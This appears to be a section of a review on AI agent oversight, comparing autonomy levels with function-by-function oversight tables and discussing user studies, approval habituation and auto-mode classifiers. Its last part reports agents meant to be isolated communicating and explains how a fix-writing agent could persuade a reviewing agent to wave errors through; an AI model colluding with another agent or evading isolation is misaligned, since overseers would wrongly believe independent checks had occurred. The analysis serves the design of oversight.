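The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. An agent could have the permission to act that ExxonMobil's level 3 grants without the self-knowledge that Mirsky's level 3 requires. A level's meaning can also change when someone adapts a scale. At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the user can only switch the agent off, while at level 5 of Safin and Balta's adaptation, the person monitors the agent and can intervene. A contract or certificate that mentions a level should therefore name the scheme and its version.

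### The power to stop the work

Suppose the billing company adds a second agent to review the first one's fixes. The second agent notices the 300 customers who moved house and writes that the list is incomplete. The first agent has no instruction to wait, so it releases the fix and sends the letters.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, note that in teams of scientific agents, names such as "critic" or "planner" describe what an agent is expected to do but may leave its decision rights unclear, so a critic can find a problem without being able to stop the work. Three of the nine parts of their 9A framework organise the work: activity, actor and authority. Authority applies to particular actions. A participant might be allowed to propose, recommend, carry out, approve, redirect, stop, reassign or escalate.

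Allocation profiles have the same gap, since "agent verifies" doesn't show whether a failed check stops the release. A fairly safe fix would be to let the reviewing agent stop a release but not start one. A false alarm would take some of the engineer's time, but a missed error could reach thousands of customers. If false alarms became common, though, the engineer might start dismissing them without reading them.

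Zheng, Pan and Lan also distinguish formal authority from influence. An engineer may make the final choice among three fixes, but the agent influences that choice by selecting which three she sees. Zheng, Pan and Lan consider human approval meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

Nobody has yet tested the relationships they propose in real scientific work. They accept that extra reviews and records take resources, and that simpler arrangements may be better for low-risk tasks with easily checked results. They suggest testing whether a critic helps by comparing teams with and without one, giving both the same model and about the same amount of computation. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the additional computation. The billing company could try this by letting the first agent use the reviewer's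 share of computation to run more tests of its own.

### Rules instead of repeated approvals

Having to authorize every action separately could overwhelm the engineer with requests. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) suggests that people instead approve rules, as institutions already do when they delegate. The rules define a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. The agent must ask about actions at the edge of the envelope, and must escalate or do nothing when an action falls outside it. If a system can only estimate whether an action is inside the envelope, it must be more certain for more serious actions. For example, the billing agent might need to be 95% sure that it is allowed to correct one invoice before doing so, but 99.9% sure before writing to two thousand people.

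This saves review time only if the estimates are accurate. An agent that is wrongly 99.9% sure of its customer list would send the letters without asking. A fixed checkpoint is therefore safer than a high confidence threshold for actions the company can't undo.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want teams to write down decisions about what to delegate as requirements before they build an agent, because teams now tend to bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings. Their proposed delegation policy covers purpose, authority, information, coordination, assurance and later changes. It grades authority in tiers, so it combines a scale of levels with a list of separate topics. They also propose recording separately whether the job needs an agent at all. For example, an ordinary script might be enough to handle a double charge with one known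 cause.

Access to data needs its own limits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may make, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An agent that reads payment dates could work out which customers are short of money, and limits on tool use alone wouldn't forbid that.

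### An oversight table for the billing agent

The table below combines several of these ideas. It splits tool use and communication into two rows each, because the two parts of each carry different risks. The "reviewing agent" is the second agent from the example above. It can hold a release but can't start one.

| Work | Who acts | Who approves | Who checks | Who can stop it | What triggers a change |
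|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: the diagnosis and the rule for choosing customers | Agent | Engineer | Engineer, using all the billing records | Engineer | If she rejects two plans in ten, she writes the next ten |
| Tool use: reading logs and invoices | Agent | Nobody, within agreed limits | Security team, from a monthly sample of queries | Engineer or security team | Any query outside the limits ends its access |
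| Tool use: releasing the fix | Agent | Engineer | Software that compares invoices before and after | Engineer, on-call colleague or reviewing agent | After 50 clean releases, a half-hour veto replaces approval; one bad release reverses this |
| Verification: testing the fix | Engineer, before seeing the agent's tests | Nobody | Colleague who plants faults | Engineer or colleague | If she misses two planted faults in a row, the colleague shares the work |
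| Communication: letters to customers | Agent | Customer service manager | Engineer, who confirms the recipients | Either of them | After one wrong letter, the manager reads the whole next batch |
| Communication: reports to the engineer | Agent | Nobody | Engineer, who compares one in ten with the log | Engineer | If a report leaves out something important, she reads the log first |

This is roughly (1,1,0,1) as a four-part profile, although the agent reads logs without individual approval. The profile doesn't record the power to stop or the triggers, and the table doesn't show who answers for the results. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, requires a named human owner for every AI output. Under that rule, the manager would own the letters and the engineer would own everything else.

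The triggers for changing an agent's tier follow Bara's advice to give an agent more freedom slowly and take it away quickly. Under *HAIF*, an agent needs three successful cycles of work to move from the first tier to the second, five for the next step and eight for the last. A critical error lowers its tier immediately, and any team member can demote it without formal approval. Bara calls these numbers estimates that still need testing.

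A short run of successes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If 5% of releases contain an error and errors are independent, an agent has a 66% chance of eight clean releases in a row but only an 8% chance of 50, which is why the table sets the threshold at 50. "Clean" means only that nobody has found an error, so weak checks would make it easier for the agent to gain more freedom. The company should also restart the count when it changes the model or the tools, much as Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate.

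Giving the agent more freedom requires other evidence too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says a single autonomy score is unnecessary and looks instead for evidence that a system is competent at the task, stays within its authorisation, reveals side effects, and can return to a safe state. Fifty clean releases provide little evidence that the agent's system can recover to a safe state. The company could test this by stopping the agent halfway through a release, in a copy of the billing system, and seeing whether the engineer can undo the changes.

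### What the table costs

Suppose, with invented times, that each run takes 70 minutes: the engineer spends 10 on the plan, 40 on verification and 5 on approving the release, and checking the letters takes 15. Sign-off requires only the release approval and the letter check, which take 20 minutes. Over 1,000 runs, the extra 50 minutes add up to about 833 hours, or £50,000 at £60 an hour.

In the earlier example, a well-informed human check left 20 fewer errors in 1,000 runs than the agent's own checks. If using the table brings the same improvement, each error prevented costs £2,500 in review time. That is worth paying if the average error costs more than £2,500, but wasteful if most errors are small overcharges that customer service can correct in five minutes.

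The company could use the full table only for the 100 runs in every 1,000 that affect the most customers, which would cut the extra cost to £5,000. If errors are spread evenly across runs, this would prevent only two, at the same cost of £2,500 each, but those two would probably be among the most expensive.

Bara's estimates suggest that such review times aren't unusual. When people review all of an agent's output before delivery, he suggests planning for 15–30% of the effort to go on specifying the work and 30–60% on validating it. In his illustrative team of six, classifying tasks takes about 30 minutes every two weeks and discussing how the arrangement worked takes another 15, which adds up to 4.5 hours of staff time if everyone attends both. These figures come from a worked scenario, not a field trial.

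The extra work that the table's complexity creates is harder to estimate. Somebody must write its 30 entries, explain them to new staff and keep them up to date, compared with one entry for a level. The table's triggers also require counts of rejected plans, clean releases and missed faults. A company with forty agents could reduce this work by writing three or four standard tables and giving each a short name, like the five company levels described earlier.

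### Do current rules use levels?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't set numbered levels of autonomy. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. These requirements are closer to the columns of the oversight table than to a single autonomy level.

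The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that corrects invoices would probably be in neither group, but a company could still use Article 14 as a checklist.

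Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework advises organisations on deploying agents responsibly. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the level of autonomy as one factor in the risk assessment, alongside access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, the complexity of the task and how much error the field can tolerate.

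Its controls apply to separate parts of an agent's work. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes reflection on plans, guardrails on tools, access limited to the data and tools the job needs, and tests of how accurately the agent uses its tools. People must also be able to override, intercept or review what the agent does. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* adds that organisations should define the important checkpoints that require human approval. The billing company could follow this guidance without giving its agent a level, but it would have to decide whether the letters are one of those checkpoints.

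## Experiments, surveys and usage records on people overseeing AI agents

A checkpoint protects the billing company's customers only if the person reviewing the work there notices when something is wrong. Since 2025, researchers have measured how people oversee language-model agents. Experiments can show whether changing the overseer's role changes the results. Surveys show what people think they would want. Usage records show what people do, but seldom whether they were right to do it.

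### Editing the plan or supervising the steps

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, come closest to testing functions separately. They recruited people online to work with an agent on six everyday jobs, such as paying off a credit card, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each step into an action. Everything happened in a simulation, so no real money moved. The analysis covers 248 people in four groups:

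| Group | Planning | Carrying out the steps | People | Jobs done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Agent alone | Agent alone | 63 | 54% |
| Steps only | Agent alone | Person approves or changes each action | 64 | 53% |
| Plan only | Person can edit the plan | Agent alone | 61 | 47% |
| Both | Person can edit the plan | Person approves or changes each action | 60 | 56% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. A ladder of autonomy levels can't rank the two middle groups against each other. A defender of ladders could argue from the averages that it hardly matters which function the person supervises.

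The individual jobs suggest that it does matter. Involving people made a significant difference to correctness in three of the six:

| Job | Where the agent went wrong | Neither | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan put both into one step, so the agent made only one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | The plan was right, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
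| Changing an alarm | The plan was right, and the agent usually followed it | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

Editing the plan helped when the plan was wrong, and supervising the steps helped when the agent carried out a good plan badly. On the alarm task, people who could edit the plan tended to make it worse. An overseer's approval is most useful at the function where the agent makes its mistakes, and a single autonomy level doesn't show which function that is.

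Three jobs is a small sample, and even the successes were modest, since 87% of the people with a say in both functions still got the currency job wrong.

The results on trust are worse. People answered yes or no to whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. count trust as calibrated when someone trusts a good plan or distrusts a flawed one. They expected editing plans to improve people's calibration, but it didn't. In every group, trust in the plans was calibrated about half the time, which is what random guessing would achieve.

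Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit plans saw the same three flawed plans and three correct ones. On average across the reported figures, about 87% of people trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the correct ones, so a company couldn't use people's trust to judge whether a plan was good. Supervising the steps didn't improve people's trust in the outcome either. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who supervised the steps reported more effort.

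GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current agent would probably get all six jobs right more often. The finding about trust may carry over better, since newer models write plans that look at least as plausible. But the participants were strangers doing invented errands for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. An engineer who has worked on the billing code for years knows things about it that could help them spot a bad plan.

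### A separate control for each function

Microsoft's research prototype *Magentic-UI* treats planning, action and verification separately (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The user edits the agent's plan and has to accept it before the agent acts on it. While the agent works, it asks for approval of some actions, and the user can take over its browser at any time. At the end, the user can check the answer by reviewing a record of each step or by asking questions.

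Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and the label determines how approval works. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling down a page never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or make a payment, so a second language model checks each click and decides whether to ask for approval.

The main result comes from simulated users. Mozannar and colleagues ran the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and writing code. Alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. With help from a language model that played the user and had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9%. With help from a simulated user that had no plan but used a stronger model, it answered 42.6%.

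These figures show that an agent can make good use of advice, but they don't measure how well people oversee it. They also can't show which control helped, because the simulated user commented on plans, answered requests for help, and gave its own answer whenever the agent failed to produce one. The well-informed version supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so those answers could account for most of the 21.6 percentage point improvement.

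Twelve real people also tried the system for an hour each, without a comparison group. Their comments differed by function. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four wanted to approve high-risk actions such as payments. Three were annoyed at having to approve a plan change they had just requested. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. The billing engineer might want one too, so that she could release a fix to one group of customers first.

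### Mistakes that get past a human check

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people verify this agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first study seems to draw on the same sessions, and therefore the same participants, as the 12 interviews about Magentic-UI, since the tasks and several quotations are identical. However, this paper adds a count of mistakes.

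In one task, people asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 ended up with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right figure. In another task, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

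The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The three formats came with different tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

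In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist next to the full record and linked the two. The agent now ran on GPT-5. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
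| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row doesn't appear in the paper but follows from its averages. People caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary record. The small gain in the first row came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. People seemed to find errors faster with the new display, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. They were clearly more confident when they were wrong with the new display, although the size of that effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval for Hedges' *g*, 0.01 to 1.88).

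Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements marked complete were a problem. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement could get one even if the agent hadn't met it.

The human verifies in both versions, so neither an autonomy level nor a bare profile would distinguish them. Asking the billing engineer how confident she felt would also mislead the company about whether a new review page works. Counting the planted faults she catches would be more useful. Where people looked also matters, since most checked the arithmetic and many of those missed an error elsewhere. The engineer would make the same mistake if she recalculated every invoice on an incomplete list.

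### Letting the agent lead

In most of these experiments, people had to review what an agent had done. In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead ran the whole job and called on the person when it needed judgment, private information or permission. For comparison, the same people also led the work themselves and used the AI as a tool. Half of the 32 participants planned trips and half wrote story outlines, with 15 minutes for each attempt.

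Tang and colleagues report better performance when the agent led, and lower workload on tasks where AI tends to outperform people, such as planning a trip within a budget. This counts against the assumption that the person should always lead the planning. But the agent also had a description of each person's strengths and detailed guidance on when and how to ask questions, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the agent leading and how much from better questions.

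The permission part of the design does resemble an allocation profile. An agent can direct the work yet lack authority over some decisions, so an engineer could let it organise her day but keep the final decision on letters. An experiment may not show whether she would make that decision well, because no one has to travel on a bad itinerary.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments, surveys or usage records compares oversight by level with oversight by function. He and colleagues varied which functions people could supervise, but nobody in their study worked from a written level or profile.

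In a direct test, researchers would give two groups of engineers the same agent with the same permissions. One group would receive an autonomy level and its standard checklist, and the other a table of functions. The researchers would plant mistakes in the plan, in the release and in the agent's reports, and count how many each group caught. They would also need to time the work, because the table is longer than the checklist and might help only by making people spend more time.

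Such a test would have to be much larger than the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. Researchers would need about 140 wrong results per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If each person reviewed four of them, each group would need 35 people, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

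### What people say they would delegate

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults' preferences, conducted between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI, and most considered themselves knowledgeable about it. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health, which produced 2,601 sets of ratings.

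For every task, people rated three things separately:

- Execution is how much of the task they would want the AI to do.
- Collaboration is how much they and the AI would need to work together for the task to succeed.
- Leadership is how far they would want the AI to lead if they did the task as a team.

The survey had no rating for authority, meaning who approves or overrides a decision. That topic came up only in written answers.

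Leadership and execution went together. After adjusting for trust and other factors, each extra point on the leadership scale went with 0.20 points more execution. An extra point of collaboration went with only 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Learning a new skill, for example, scored above average on both execution and collaboration. If collaboration were simply the opposite of automation, it should have fallen as execution rose. (The question asked how much collaboration a task would need, though, which is not quite the same as how involved people want to be.)

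In 66% of the 2,156 usable written answers, people asked the AI to help or work alongside them. In 48%, they asked it to do the task itself, and 26% of answers contained both requests. If the two requests were unrelated, about 32% would contain both, so people do treat them as alternatives to some extent. But they are far from strict opposites, because the overlap could have been as low as 14%.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or final authority. The evidence for oversight and final authority is weak, since by their own count only 9% of the written answers explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or override. People were asked how the AI should perform the task, so many may have taken their own veto for granted. A separate rating for authority would have shown whether they did.

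The billing company couldn't derive a safe profile from people's preferences alone, even if they were measured perfectly. People wanted to hand over the entire task more often in communication than in any other area (25% of ratings, compared with 15% overall). They may reasonably dislike writing messages, but that doesn't justify letting an agent send letters that the company can't take back.

A 2025 Stanford University survey asked workers about their jobs using a single scale of human agency. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations, according to a summary by Wheeler and colleagues. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered necessary.

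One scale was enough to reveal that disagreement, and asking several questions about each of 844 tasks would have burdened everyone. But an engineer who chooses "equal partnership" could mean that she plans while the agent writes code, or that she works through every step with it. A company would have to ask her which she meant before it could give her what she wanted.

### Approving less and interrupting more

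The largest record of what overseers do comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its use from late 2025 to early 2026, when it asked the user before each action by default.

Users could set all approvals to automatic. Those with fewer than 50 past sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

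The experienced users had moved from approving actions to observing them, which a ladder of autonomy levels would record only as a move up one level. They were also stepping in nearly twice as often, so the kind of oversight they provided had changed too. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

That is plausible, but the figures don't prove that people were watching well. Experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more correction, and people who found the agent frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session. People also interrupted for different reasons: 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had already received enough help. An interruption also helps only if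 it comes in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but an agent can send many letters in that time.

The agent paused on its own more often than people interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on an agent to ask for help, but it doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments or every time it should have.

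Anthropic also sampled about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action and interrupt its staff about once in 125 actions. But the estimate relies on Claude's classification of each action, and Claude could see little of the surrounding system. Reversible actions can also do harm, since a wrong balance may sit in a customer's account for weeks before anybody corrects it.

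### Dangerous commands among routine ones

Frequent prompts seem to make people approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them.

A single level such as "approver" would cover requests to approve both commands and plans, yet people treat the two differently. The figures don't show that people judge plans better than commands. Most commands are safe, so approving 97% of them might be right. People can reject a sound plan because they prefer another one, much as the Magentic-UI users edited plans to suit their tastes. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans as readily as good ones.

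Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with habituation, though testers who saw 50 requests may have differed from those who saw fewer. None of them was working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose customers would get the wrong bill. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

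Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an "auto mode" in which software checks each action instead of the user. The software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that the software allowed, so using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few doubtful cases instead of clicking through dozens of routine ones first, but the study didn't test that.

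The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Willison worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, a risk that depends little on how carefully people read approval requests.

In the earlier example of the billing company's letters, an engineer's approval cost £30 a batch and was worth paying for if she caught more than 60% of the bad batches. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would prevent only about £7 of expected damage. An engineer who spends £30 of her time reading each batch would probably catch more than the testers did, since they could approve a command in a second. But her catch rate could fall towards theirs if she started approving batches without reading them.

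Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans from 14 August 2026, so records from earlier that year describe habits formed under a different default. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The user then has to take over when something is probably wrong, after a long time with nothing to approve. In the 1996 monitoring experiment, ten minutes of manual control improved people's detection of failures, which suggests that users might benefit from some practice before they have to take over.

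### Permissions for particular tools

Users who tire of an agent's constant permission requests don't have to switch off all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent originally asked before running commands or changing files, and that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. One remedy is a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can do little damage, but someone has to configure it for each new ability. Another is a setting that removes all the requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

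Users can also write rules that let particular commands run without approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had done so. These rules resemble function profiles that people made for themselves, but many were very broad. For example, a rule allowing any Python program permits almost anything, because the agent can write one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. A profile that allows Python but requires approval for deleting files would therefore offer much less protection than it seems to.

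Anthropic deals with this by having auto mode ignore the broadest rules and consider what an action would do. Sending code to a company's private store may be routine, while sending it to a public one with the same tool may leak it. The billing company has the same problem if its agent uses one program to email both the engineer and the customers, so the permission has to depend on the recipient as well as the program.

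Some people already oversee agents differently depending on the task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all the code he writes, often in three or four sessions at a time, but goes back to checking each item himself when the agent reviews another person's code for him. This is one man's habit, reported in a company's customer story, but it is sensible because he is the first to see mistakes in his own code, whereas a colleague receives a careless review directly.

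### Messages between agents

An investigation published in August 2026 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. Greenblatt (2026) summarises it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The oversight table for the billing agent has rows for letters to customers and reports to the engineer, but none for messages between the agent that writes the fix and the agent that reviews it. It needs one because those messages can affect how many errors the review catches. Suppose the first agent's own check leaves 30 errors in every 1,000 runs, and an independent reviewing agent would catch 40% of those, leaving 18. If the first agent can send the reviewer a persuasive argument for the fix, the reviewer may approve everything, and all 30 errors would remain while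 the engineer still believed that two separate checks had taken place.

Writing "no messages" in the new row would only record what the company wants. To enforce the rule, the company would have to give the two agents separate accounts and storage, block connections between them, and let the reviewer see the code and billing records but not the first agent's comments. Someone should then try to pass a message between the agents, including indirectly, such as through a note in a shared log, and repeat the test whenever either agent gets a new tool.
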